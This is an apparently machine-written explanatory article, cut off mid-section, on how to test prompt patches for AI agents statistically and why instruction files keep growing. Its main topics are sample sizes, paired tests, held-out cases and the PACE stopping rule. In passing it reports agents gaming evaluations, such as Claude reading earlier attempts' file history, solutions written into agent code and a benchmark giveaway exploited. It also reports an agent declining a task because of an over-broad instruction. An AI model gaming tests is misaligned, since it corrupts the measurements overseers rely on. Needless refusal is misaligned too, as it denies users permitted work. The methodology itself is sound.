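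A long series of passes is better evidence. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of n passes in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five runs, 5.2% for 28 and 4.7% for 29. People usually call a result implausible if its probability is below 5%, so the owner needs 29 passes in a row before he can conclude that the failure rate has fallen below 10%.

| Failure rate before the patch | Clean runs needed |
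|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For low failure rates, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. That rate must be specific to the task, so the owner should first measure it by replaying the task with the old prompt.

An owner who waits for a clean series will also miss good patches. A patch that halves the failure rate from 10% to 5% would get through 29 runs without a failure only 23% of the time. To detect an improvement like that, the owner has to compare the success rates with and without the patch.

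### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan a comparison around two numbers. The significance level, typically 5%, is how often the test finds a difference when there is none. The power, typically 80%, is how often it finds a real difference of a given size. To meet both targets, the true gain has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured gain. If the owner tests each version on its own random sample of requests, the number of runs per version is therefore

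n = 2.8² × (variance of one old result + variance of one new result) / gain²

The earlier formula, p(1 − p), gives variances of 0.09 and 0.0475 at success rates of 90% and 95%, so n is about 430 runs per version, or 860 in total.

| Success rate before and after | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | about 17 |
| 70% to 90% | about 60 |
| 80% to 90% | about 200 |
| 90% to 95% | about 430 |
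| 90% to 92% | about 3,200 |

An owner who can run the agent 20 times can confirm a large improvement but not a modest one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports comparable numbers for real coding agents. Detecting a planned model upgrade on one programming task took about 21 runs of each version, and telling similar agents apart took between 39 and 113.

Small gains are also hard to detect on large benchmarks. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent repeatedly on 500 software issues, its score had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points. They warn that a rise from 31% to 33% between two single runs could easily be luck. By the formula above, detecting a 2-point gain at that spread takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 35.

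### Running both prompts on the same cases

If the two prompts handle different requests, one may get easier requests by chance. The owner can remove that source of error by pairing, or running both prompts on the same cases. A case is a win if only the new prompt passes, a loss if only the old one passes, and a tie if both pass or both fail. Ties provide no evidence about which prompt is better.

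If a is the share of all cases that are wins and b is the share that are losses, the gain is a − b, and its variance per case is a + b − (a − b)². Suppose the patch fixes 7% of cases and breaks 2%, which is again a 5-point gain. The variance is then 0.0875 instead of 0.1375, and the owner needs about 280 pairs, or 560 runs instead of 860.

Pairing only saves runs if some cases are harder than others. Suppose every case passes 90% of the time with the old prompt and 95% with the new one. Chance alone then produces many wins and losses. Wins make up 9.5% of cases, losses make up 4.5%, and the owner needs 430 pairs, so pairing saves nothing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared language models on public test questions and found that pairing typically saved more than half the cases. Across 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times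 as many cases as the paired one. Pairing will probably save less for agents whose results vary a lot from run to run.

Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with sample-size calculators. For three of the five formulas and tools he checked, applying the usual adjustment for pairing gives half the number of cases needed. In his example, the result is 515 cases instead of 1,028, which lowers the chance of detecting the improvement from 80% to about 50%.

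A single new failure doesn't prove that the patch broke anything, because the new prompt may have failed by chance. Rerunning the case a few times with both prompts helps separate a breakage from chance. *VERSE* (2026) describes an automatic editing system that, after each edit, lists the test cases the edit fixed or broke and whether each change held on a rerun.

Listing results by case also shows when one case accounts for much of the gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks but by 0.300 on a single task.

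Every run should start from the same clean state. If the first run issues the refund, the second will find the order already refunded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a subtler case, in which Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the file history from earlier attempts.

### Cases that played no part in writing the patch

An instruction to approve returns of kettles ordered 33 days ago would pass the owner's original test every time but help almost nobody else. To find out whether a patch works more generally, the owner needs a held-out set, meaning test cases that nobody used to write or choose the patch.

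In *Fixing failures without overfitting*, a guide from the agent-testing company LangWatch, @_rchaves_ and @andrewgardejoia (2026) write that the cases people use to tune a prompt are like a model's training data. They advise setting aside some cases that the person writing the fix never reads. A patch that passes the familiar cases but fails the unread ones is too specific.

When an owner picks the best of several wordings on one small test set, the winner's score is likely to be too high, even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose an owner tries ten wordings on 40 cases each, and every wording has a true success rate of 90%. The best of the ten will score about 97% on average, so the owner will adopt it expecting 97% and get 90%. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), language models searched for better versions of an agent, and in 115 of 162 searches the final version's test score was lower than the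 best score seen during the search. Some of that drop may have come from differences between the tasks used in the search and those used in the final test.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an automatic system revise a coding agent using 45 tasks and pick the best version using 10 more. On 34 held-out tasks, the chosen versions changed the success rates of three models by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points, an average of about zero. With only 34 tasks, a true gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of a large one.

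A held-out set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If the owner looks at its results, rewords the patch and tests again, he has started tuning the patch to those cases too. A shop with 50 requests a week can regularly add new cases and move the old ones to the familiar set.

Fresh cases don't protect against a flaw that all the cases share. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found such a flaw in LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In all 85 questions with an option saying that a stronger result can be proved, that option is correct. An instruction file that told models to favour it raised their scores by 27 to 37 points on test questions, but didn't help on questions without the option. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem with ALFWorld, a simulated household. On average, 89% of the gain there came from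 overfitting, including solutions written directly into the agent's code, even though the gain carried over to the held-out tasks.

If the shop's test set consisted only of customers who deserved refunds, an agent that always says yes would get full marks. In teaching Claude when to search the web, Anthropic had to deal with both missed searches and unnecessary ones. Its test set included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple.

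### The PACE rule, step by step

The sample sizes above assume that the owner fixes the number of cases in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. A useless patch has a 3% chance of winning the first five untied cases, a result that is significant in an ordinary test. If it loses one of them, it can still reach significance at seven wins to one loss, then at nine to two, and so on. An owner who checks after every case will therefore accept a useless patch more than 5% of the time.

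ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a rule in June 2026 that allows for this. The name stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, and "anytime-valid" means that the error rate holds no matter when the owner stops. The procedure is short:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Draw a test case and run both the old and the new prompt on it.
3. If both pass or both fail, discard the case.
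4. If only the new prompt passes, multiply the evidence by 1.5. If only the old prompt passes, multiply it by 0.5.
5. Accept the patch as soon as the evidence reaches 20. If the cases run out first, keep the old prompt.

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and, on each untied case, bets half of what he has at even odds that the new prompt will win. If the patch is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so each bet multiplies his money by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. The game is fair, so he can't expect to leave with more than 1 unit. If more than one such gambler in 20 reached 20 units and stopped there, the gamblers would leave with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible. A useless patch therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, however often the owner looks.

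Seven straight wins bring the evidence to 17.1, and the eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough. One loss along the way raises the requirement to ten wins. The table compares these requirements with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, for which the owner has to fix the number of untied cases in advance.

| Losses | Wins needed under PACE | Wins needed in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
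| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |

The test requires the extra wins because the owner is free to stop at any time. They can therefore end it early when a patch is obviously good, and they don't need to guess the size of the gain beforehand.

PACE has little power to detect small gains. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so a patch has to win more than 63% of the untied cases for the evidence to grow in the long run. A patch that fixes 7% of cases and breaks 2% wins 78% of the untied cases, but only 9% of all cases are untied, so the evidence would take a little over 200 cases on average to reach 20. With 40 test cases, the owner would accept this patch less than 1% of the time.

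The 5% limit also applies to each patch separately. An owner who tests 20 useless patches can expect to accept up to one of them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a stricter scheme that divides a single error budget among all the edits an agent ever makes. Sengupta left the scheme out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

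### PACE with and without a real improvement to find

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the common rule of keeping an edit if the score rose. The tests used three versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models solved school mathematics problems, and a separate language model suggested one change to their prompt per round. Both rules used the same 40 test cases throughout. ZayxShawn also audited the accepted edits on 120 cases that neither rule used, and counted an edit as false if accuracy stayed the same or fell.

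In one experiment, the original prompt was already adequate, and there was no large improvement to find. The models' word choice was partly random, so their scores still varied. The table gives averages over three runs for each model.

| Model | Edits accepted if the score rose | Share of those that were false | Change in accuracy under that rule | Edits accepted by PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 per run | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 per run |
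| 1.5B | 15.3 per run | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 per run |
| 3B | 13.3 per run | 100% | none | 0 |

So many edits pass because 40 cases is a small sample. If two identical prompts each have a 90% success rate and each is run afresh on 40 cases, the second scores higher than the first about 43% of the time.

The loss of accuracy is less certain than the number of useless edits. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 between runs, and the 1.5B model lost 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0. The 3B model lost nothing, although every edit it accepted was false. The audit also counts an edit as false if it makes no difference to accuracy, and most of those edits made none. Under PACE, accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value.

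In another experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would produce a large gain, and ran each model five times. PACE accepted exactly one edit per run, the removal of that instruction. The score-rose rule also accepted that removal, but it accepted about three edits per run, of which 42% were false for the 1.5B model and 30% for the 3B model.

The 1.5B model gained 57 points under both rules. The 3B model gained 74 points under PACE and 54 under the other rule, but the lower figure varied so much between runs that chance could explain the difference. PACE also needed about 18% fewer test runs with the 1.5B model because it stopped early. The 0.5B model couldn't solve the problems even without the harmful instruction, so there was no improvement to find.

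Removing a milder harmful instruction could raise the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points and made no false edits. The score-rose rule gained all 18, but 17% of its edits were false. PACE's tradeoff of a smaller gain for fewer false edits would be worse when there is less to gain.

The pattern held on a second arithmetic test and on multiple-choice science questions with no planted gain. It also held when ZayxShawn varied the number of test cases from 20 to 80 and the error limit from 1% to 10%. But a simple paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well as PACE in both main experiments. Most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence, and the betting scheme mainly made it possible to stop early.

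The experiments tested small models from 2024 on single questions, with three to five runs per condition, and one independent researcher did all the work. The planted gains of 18 to 74 points are also much larger than most patches to a working agent could produce. The results are good evidence that keeping every patch that raises the score means accepting some gains that are only noise. They don't show how often PACE would detect a typical useful patch, and the calculation above suggests it rarely would with 40 cases.

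### Later work on accepting edits

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a related rule on four newer models and five benchmarks. The rule treats each case where the old and new prompts score differently as a coin toss. Out of eight such cases, a useless patch would win all eight only once in 256 attempts, but it would win at least five 36% of the time. A rule that keeps any patch that raises the score would accept both results, while SAGE's rule accepts only the first. SAGE's rule can also count a loss more heavily than a win, and it limits the share of previously passing cases that a patch may break.

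SAGE produced a higher final score than the score-rose rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing the prompts case by case accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added 2.5. In 19 combinations, accepted edits also broke a smaller share of the cases that had previously passed. For the model DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a test of office documents, that share fell from 42.8% to zero.

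The size of the improvement is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give one final score per combination and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the search. Some of the biggest gains were on LiveMathematicianBench, where choosing the giveaway option wins many cases and loses few. A strict acceptance rule would keep an edit that taught the agent this trick.

Zeng and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding real improvements. They collected 100 pieces of written advice for coding agents and measured how much each one helped on 11 command-line tasks over many runs. A single run identified the better of two pieces of advice 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full transcripts identified the better one 45% to 49% of the time.

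They also reran every version that two automatic prompt-editing systems had kept over 16 searches. The systems had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end, but with eight runs per task instead of one, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. In a separate collection of 100 pieces of advice, the best one did raise the success rate on ten new tasks from an average of 49.2% to 57.5%, though picking the highest of 100 scores exaggerates its lead. A stricter acceptance rule would have prevented many of the useless edits, but identifying the useful ones would still have taken more runs.

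Cases that used to pass deserve particular attention because there are so many of them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose checking separately how much a change helps where the agent was failing and how much it alters results where the agent was succeeding. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, and its owner can establish only that a patch moves the success rate on the other 90% by no more than 2 points. In the worst case, the patch lowers overall success by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points there, so it has to raise success on the failing 10% by more than 18 points to guarantee a net gain.

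### When only a handful of runs is affordable

Many owners can't pay for 280 pairs or don't have 280 suitable requests, but they can still test for large effects. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough to see in a small sample.

The evidence for a patch is clearest when a task fails every replay with the old prompt and passes every replay with the new one. Chance alone would produce this split one time in 252 with five runs of each prompt, one in 70 with four, and one in 20 with three. Owners who can run only a few replays should therefore use them on tasks that fail persistently.

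The remaining runs should go to similar requests where the patch might do damage. The LangWatch guide suggests pairing every new prohibition with a legitimate request the agent might now refuse by mistake, and rerunning the failed case in different words. This check will catch only serious breakages, because a patch that breaks a quarter of such requests can still get through ten cases without a loss.

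More detailed scoring gets more information from each run. Zeng and colleagues measured how often an agent performed one intermediate step, running checks without hiding their error messages, and found that this rate had 13 to 57 times less noise than the agent's pass-or-fail results. The shop owner could similarly record whether the agent looked up the delivery date. This would help him see whether the patch changed the agent's behaviour, but he should judge the patch's value by the refund decisions, because an agent can follow the instruction and still get the refund wrong.

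The owner can also run fewer of the cases that nearly always come out the same way. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) cut the number of test runs by 80% without lowering final performance, by choosing tasks likely to distinguish between versions of an agent. Their method corrects for the uneven selection when it estimates the overall score. For example, if the owner tests one in five of his reliable cases, each loss among them should count five times.

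An owner who isn't in a hurry can spread a PACE test over several weeks. Each week, he runs both prompts on a few new requests in a test copy of the shop's systems and carries the evidence score forward. A patch that fixes 30% of relevant requests and breaks 2% would need about 30 relevant requests on average, which takes six weeks at five a week. The patch that fixes 7% and breaks 2% would take most of a year at that rate.

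If the evidence is still unclear after the last test run, the decision should depend on what the patch is for. The owner should keep the old prompt if the patch only changes the tone or strengthens a warning, since there is little reason to make such a change without a measured improvement. He can keep a patch that adds a missing fact about the shop's policy, which the agent has no other way to learn, if it fixed a persistent failure and the tests on similar requests showed no new ones.

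In the kettle case, suppose the agent refuses the refund in all five replays without the instruction and grants it in all five with the instruction. The owner should then try a return 29 days after delivery, one 31 days after, an order that arrived in two parcels, and an order that hasn't arrived yet. The instruction to count from delivery, never from the order date, gives the agent two possible starting dates for the split order and none for the undelivered one. If the agent handles either order badly, he will have to reword the instruction and test it again.

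## What happens as patches accumulate

Suppose the shop owner's instruction about delivery dates passes its tests and stays in the prompt. A year later he has added thirty more, for late parcels, gift cards and damaged goods. Each instruction had to pass a test before he added it, but he can keep it indefinitely without testing it again.

### How instruction files grow

Chakrabarti traced 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public software projects. The number of instructions in the average file rose 226% from the first version. Excluding wholesale rewrites, the average edit added 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

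The average is high because some files grew enormously. The median file gained only 19%, and about a quarter of the projects ended with fewer instructions than they started with. Many files barely change after they are created. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found only one recorded modification in 40% of the files it analysed. In the 83 projects that Cai and colleagues examined, only 117 of 325 files had changed at all. The files that grow steadily are the ones people keep working on, and some of those get long. In Chakrabarti's collection, the median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten had more than 131.

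Instruction files also grow for reasons other than failures. In Cai and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers said they change instructions to correct errors, and nearly half said they build up a file by adding instructions when the AI makes a mistake. But when the researchers classified 511 changes whose purpose was clear from the projects' records, only 32 (6%) corrected an error. The records may undercount corrections, because the purpose was clear for only a third of all changes, and a developer who adds "do not edit the generated files" may not mention the failure that prompted it. Of the 32 corrections, 22 added an instruction and three deleted one. Only nine of the 511 changes removed an instruction because it had become obsolete or redundant.

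In Chakrabarti's data, two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, which are single edits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty, so some projects may have abandoned the file.

After a rewrite, the file usually starts growing again. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten edits on either side of their first rewrite. If the typical file's size just before the rewrite is set at 100 instructions, it had 79 instructions ten edits earlier, 27 right after the rewrite and 39 after ten more edits. On this scale, it gained instructions more slowly after the rewrite, adding about 12 in ten edits compared with 21 in the ten before. Chakrabarti calls the regrowth faster because the file grew 4.8% per edit, compared with 2.8% before, but the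 4.8% is of a much smaller file.

Chakrabarti also writes that prompts grow "until agents become non-functional", but the rewrites don't support this. Of 1,018 descriptions that developers attached to them, 5% mention that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and none mentions that it had stopped working.

### Why old instructions stay

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to forgetting. The person who adds an instruction knows which failure it was meant to prevent, but a year later nobody may remember. The instruction stays because keeping it does no obvious harm, while deleting it could bring the failure back.

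Deleting an instruction to see whether it is needed can give a misleading result. Suppose the shop's prompt contains both "count the 30 days from delivery" and "use the delivery date to decide on returns". If the owner removes either one, the agent still handles refunds correctly, so each looks unnecessary. If he removes both, the old failure returns. To rule out every such overlap, he would have to test every combination of instructions, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations.

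The owner can still prune the prompt by removing one instruction at a time, testing the agent, and continuing from the shorter prompt if nothing breaks. If two instructions overlap, the owner removes the first, and testing without the second then shows that it has to stay. This takes 39 rounds of testing and may not find the shortest possible prompt. The greater obstacle is the number of runs in each round. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% success takes about 430 runs of each version, so 39 rounds would take about 17,000 runs.

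The history of deletions fits the forgetting explanation. People become less likely to delete an instruction as it ages, with the chance halving about every three edits to the file. An instruction's author is also 1.33 times as likely as another person to delete it, which makes sense if authors remember why they wrote it.

Chakrabarti derives a growth formula from this pattern. Let h(k) be the chance that somebody deletes an instruction at the kth edit after its arrival, if it has lasted that long. The share of instructions still in the file after a edits is

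S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

and S(0) is 1. If each edit adds A instructions, the expected number in the file after t edits is

A × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)]

With a constant deletion chance h, the sum in brackets approaches 1/h, so the file stops growing at A/h instructions. In Chakrabarti's fit to the data, however, the chance fades with age:

h(k) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222k)

The deletion rate starts at about 6% and falls so quickly that 74.5% of instructions are never deleted. Apart from a few recent additions that people will soon delete, the expected number of instructions is therefore 0.745 × A × t, which grows linearly for as long as people keep editing.

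| Edits since the instruction arrived | Still in the file if the deletion chance fades | Still in the file if the chance stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% |
| 10 | 77% | 60% |
| 20 | 75% | 36% |
| 100 | 75% | under 1% |

If each edit adds two instructions and the chance of removing an existing instruction fades, the file has about 150 instructions after 100 edits and is still growing. If that chance stays constant, the file levels off at 40 instructions.

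The formula leaves out wholesale rewrites, so it describes only the growth between them. Deletions could also become rarer as instructions age even if nobody forgot anything, because people may delete the plainly bad instructions early and leave those that are harder to fault. This alternative fits the data badly in Chakrabarti's main analysis. But in a second analysis, which combined the projects differently, the forgetting explanation scored 0.66 and the alternative 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The evidence therefore supports the forgetting explanation but is not conclusive.

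### An experiment with recorded reasons

A better test is to give some people the reasons and withhold them from others. Chakrabarti did this with language models in place of people. The experiment used IFEval, a public set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a set number of sentences. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and had one model, the maintainer, work them out by editing a prompt for a second model, the writer.

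In each round, the writer produced an answer and a program checked it against two of the hidden requirements. The maintainer got a vague complaint about any failure, for example that the word count was off. It could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a fresh copy of the model as maintainer, which remembered nothing from earlier rounds. In one version, the maintainer attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it, a guess at the hidden requirement, and the guesses it had already ruled out. The next maintainer could read these comments, but the writer never saw them.

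After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the prompts without comments contained 211% more instructions than the original tasks needed, while those with comments contained 1.4% more. The original tasks had only two or three instructions each, so the prompts ended up with roughly seven instructions without comments and two with them.

Shorter runs of 15 rounds help explain the result. Maintainers who wrote comments but couldn't read earlier ones kept more instructions than those who could. Maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks deleted as freely as those who read relevant comments, but their prompts met 5 percentage points fewer of the hidden requirements. So comments of any kind encouraged deletion, and relevant ones helped maintainers choose what to delete.

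The extra instructions did no measurable harm in the 51-round experiment. Long and short prompts both met 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with 86% for the original instructions. Extra instructions may have done some harm when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, maintained the prompts. Without comments, its prompts grew to nearly seven times the necessary size in 15 rounds. With comments, they met about 8 percentage points more of the requirements, though the uncertainty is almost as large as the gain.

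Chakrabarti also pruned real instruction files from 11 projects, using reasons a model had reconstructed from each project's history. Two other models judged how well an agent then followed the projects' instructions across 680 task-instruction pairs.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
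| Pruned by a model without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti's headline improvement of 17.7% compares careful pruning with the projects' own rewrites. Compared with leaving the file alone, pruning with reasons gained only 2 points. Both the drastic rewrite and the pruning without reasons scored more than 4 points below the original file. People seem to be right to hesitate before deleting instructions they don't understand, at least when they have no record of what the instructions are for.

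Such records are rare. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the public projects contain a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Any given edit is a third less likely to be a wholesale rewrite if the file has ever contained such a phrase, although careful teams may simply be better at both recording reasons and avoiding rewrites.

### Six weeks of learning from every mistake

The public histories seldom show which failure led to which instruction. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept a record that does, for a private collection of documents and small programs for job applications, language study and personal paperwork. Three agent tools edited the collection daily. The policy was to turn every mistake that could plausibly happen again into a written instruction or an automatic check, and to log the reason.

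Written instructions fixed 23 of the 118 failures in the record, and automatic checks or other changes to programs and settings fixed 38. For the other 57, correcting the affected document was enough.

Even so, the text that agents might have to read grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, to about 3.5 times its original length. When the main instruction file reached 3,543 words, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a limit on its length. That file shrank, but much of its content moved to other files that agents open as needed. A manual clean-up on day 20 cut the total by 32%, but by day 41 it had grown back to 15,122 words.

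The log also records whether each kind of failure came back after its fix. "Did not come back" means at least seven days passed without another failure of the same kind.

| Kind of failure | Number | Came back | Did not come back | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or its supplier's service | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
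| Clash between copies of the files | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Breach of an instruction | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 came back. This makes the fixes look worse than they were, because a failure counted as having returned as soon as anything similar happened, but counted as gone only after a week with no similar failure. The categories are also broad. For example, one check made sure that the documentation gave the right number of programs. It stopped that error, but the files kept changing, and within days other statements were out of date. These counted as the same kind of failure.

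Some fixes caused new failures. To stop agents from working on old copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that fetched the latest versions every few minutes. The timer kept running while agents worked, and sometimes created conflicts in the files they were editing.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

To look for fixes that were no longer needed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the files for each of five fixes, one as they stood just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times on each copy.

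| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written instruction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that wiped unsaved notes | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
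| Greatly overestimating how long a job would take | Written instruction | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The agent tested four fixes in replays. Two of the three replays that made a fix seem unnecessary can't show whether it is still needed. The cover-letter replay tested an automatic check for long dashes, but both copies kept a written ban on them. The agent never wrote a long dash, possibly because of that ban, so the check had nothing to catch.

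In the replay of the wiped notes, the fix blocks a dangerous command. The agent didn't try to run that command in any of the six runs, so the block was never triggered. It is there for the rare occasion when an agent does try, and six ordinary runs give little idea of how often that might happen.

Only the replay of the reversed decision removed a written instruction and put the agent in the situation the instruction was meant for. Even in that test, an agent that makes the mistake 63% of the time would have a 5% chance of avoiding it three runs in a row.

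Replays on older models show why a fix can become unnecessary, though the numbers are tiny. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 together wrote a long dash in two of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and a Google model wrote none in 12. The instruction about time estimates may never have worked, since Sonnet 4.5 overestimated in two of three runs without it and two of three with it.

The agent declined the fifth task because another instruction told it to stop and ask before doing non-essential work near a deadline. The restored files contained old deadlines, and the computer's clock made them look imminent. Across all five tasks, this instruction stopped seven of the 30 runs. Nobody could have predicted that from reading the instruction about time estimates.

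### Whether each instruction gets weaker in a long file

Most of the instructions in a shop's prompt have no bearing on any particular message. A refund request may involve four of them, but not the ones about gift cards and damaged goods. Many people expect an agent to neglect some of its instructions as their number grows, and Chakrabarti cites two sets of tests, FollowBench and WildIFEval, as evidence that models follow instructions less well when a request contains more of them. Chakrabarti concludes that the median file of 39 instructions is well past the point where this begins. But those tests count requirements that a single answer has to meet all at once.

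An agent also becomes less likely to meet every requirement simply because there are more of them. If it follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them about 90% of the time when there are two, 60% when there are ten and 36% when there are twenty. This drop occurs even if added instructions don't make existing ones harder to follow. To test whether they do, a researcher has to measure how often the agent follows one particular instruction as others are added.

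McMillan's experiment with the marker comment did this. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the marker. With it, the share of functions that carried the marker varied little with the length of the file:

| Lines in the file | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 65.2% |
| 250 | 67.7% |
| 500 | 64.0% |

Moving the instruction from the top of the file to the bottom lowered the rate from 67.7% to 61.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. McMillan could not rule out effects of up to about 6 points from position or from splitting the text among several files. The evidence that length and contradiction made no difference was stronger.

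Contradictions do occur in practice. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections in projects with more than one kind of instruction file, and 16% of the pairs contained divergent guidance. In one location-tracking application, one file requires Prettier to check the code's formatting, while the other requires a rival program, Biome. McMillan created a similar conflict by adding a second file that forbade comments like the marker. The agent wrote the marker in 64.1% of functions with the conflict and 63.7% without it.

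The results for length and contradiction might not carry over to instructions harder than this one. Even with this instruction, the agent left the marker out of 40% of functions when it had only 25 lines to read.

How much the agent had already written mattered more. With each further function in a session, the odds of including the marker fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts with 80% compliance is down to 69% ten functions later. The decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. In one kind of file for a new dashboard, the rate fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. An owner who sees an agent neglect an instruction late in a long task might add a second, sterner version to the prompt, but that doesn't address the cause if the agent is losing track of the instruction as it works.

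### Success rates and running costs

Even if the agent still follows every instruction, the file as a whole may not improve its work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 software tasks from popular projects that had no instruction file and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had provided one. The agents worked without a file, with a model-generated one and, where available, with the developers' own.

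Generated files lowered the success rate by about half a point on the first set and 2 points on the second, and both differences could easily be chance. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. That could also be chance, but a rough calculation from the reported significance level suggests that the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a useful gain of about 6 points.

The increase in cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second. Developers' files raised it by at most 19% on average. The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools named in the instructions. For example, they used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

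The cost of an instruction depends on how much work it adds. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear link between a file's length and either cost or success. But when they removed the advice about testing from the generated files, one agent became 21% cheaper to run on one set of tasks and 16% cheaper on the other, with no significant change in its success rate. If a developer responds to one failure by adding "always run the full test suite", the agent has to run the suite on every later task, which makes each one more expensive.

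Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's instruction file. With the file, the median running time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the agent produced fell 17%.

These savings don't necessarily mean lower costs, because an agent reads far more text than it writes, and the total didn't change significantly. More importantly, Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the changes were correct. They reviewed 50 of the tasks, but only to confirm that the agent had produced something substantial and relevant. An agent can finish sooner because it knows where to look or because it skips a check. The tasks were also small, with at most 100 changed lines in five files, and the researchers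 chose projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) adds that Lulla and colleagues did not control for how the file reaches the agent, which may load all of it at the start or look up parts when needed.

The two studies show that having a file changes an agent's behavior more reliably than it improves the result, but neither compares a short file with the same file after a year of patches. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, files drawn at random raised the success rate as much as expert-written ones. A higher score after adding instructions therefore doesn't prove that their content was useful.

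Another test by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that an instruction file's content matters when an agent can't find the same information elsewhere. After they removed all other documentation from the projects, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average. Before that, such files had mostly repeated what was available elsewhere.

### Choosing which instructions to remove

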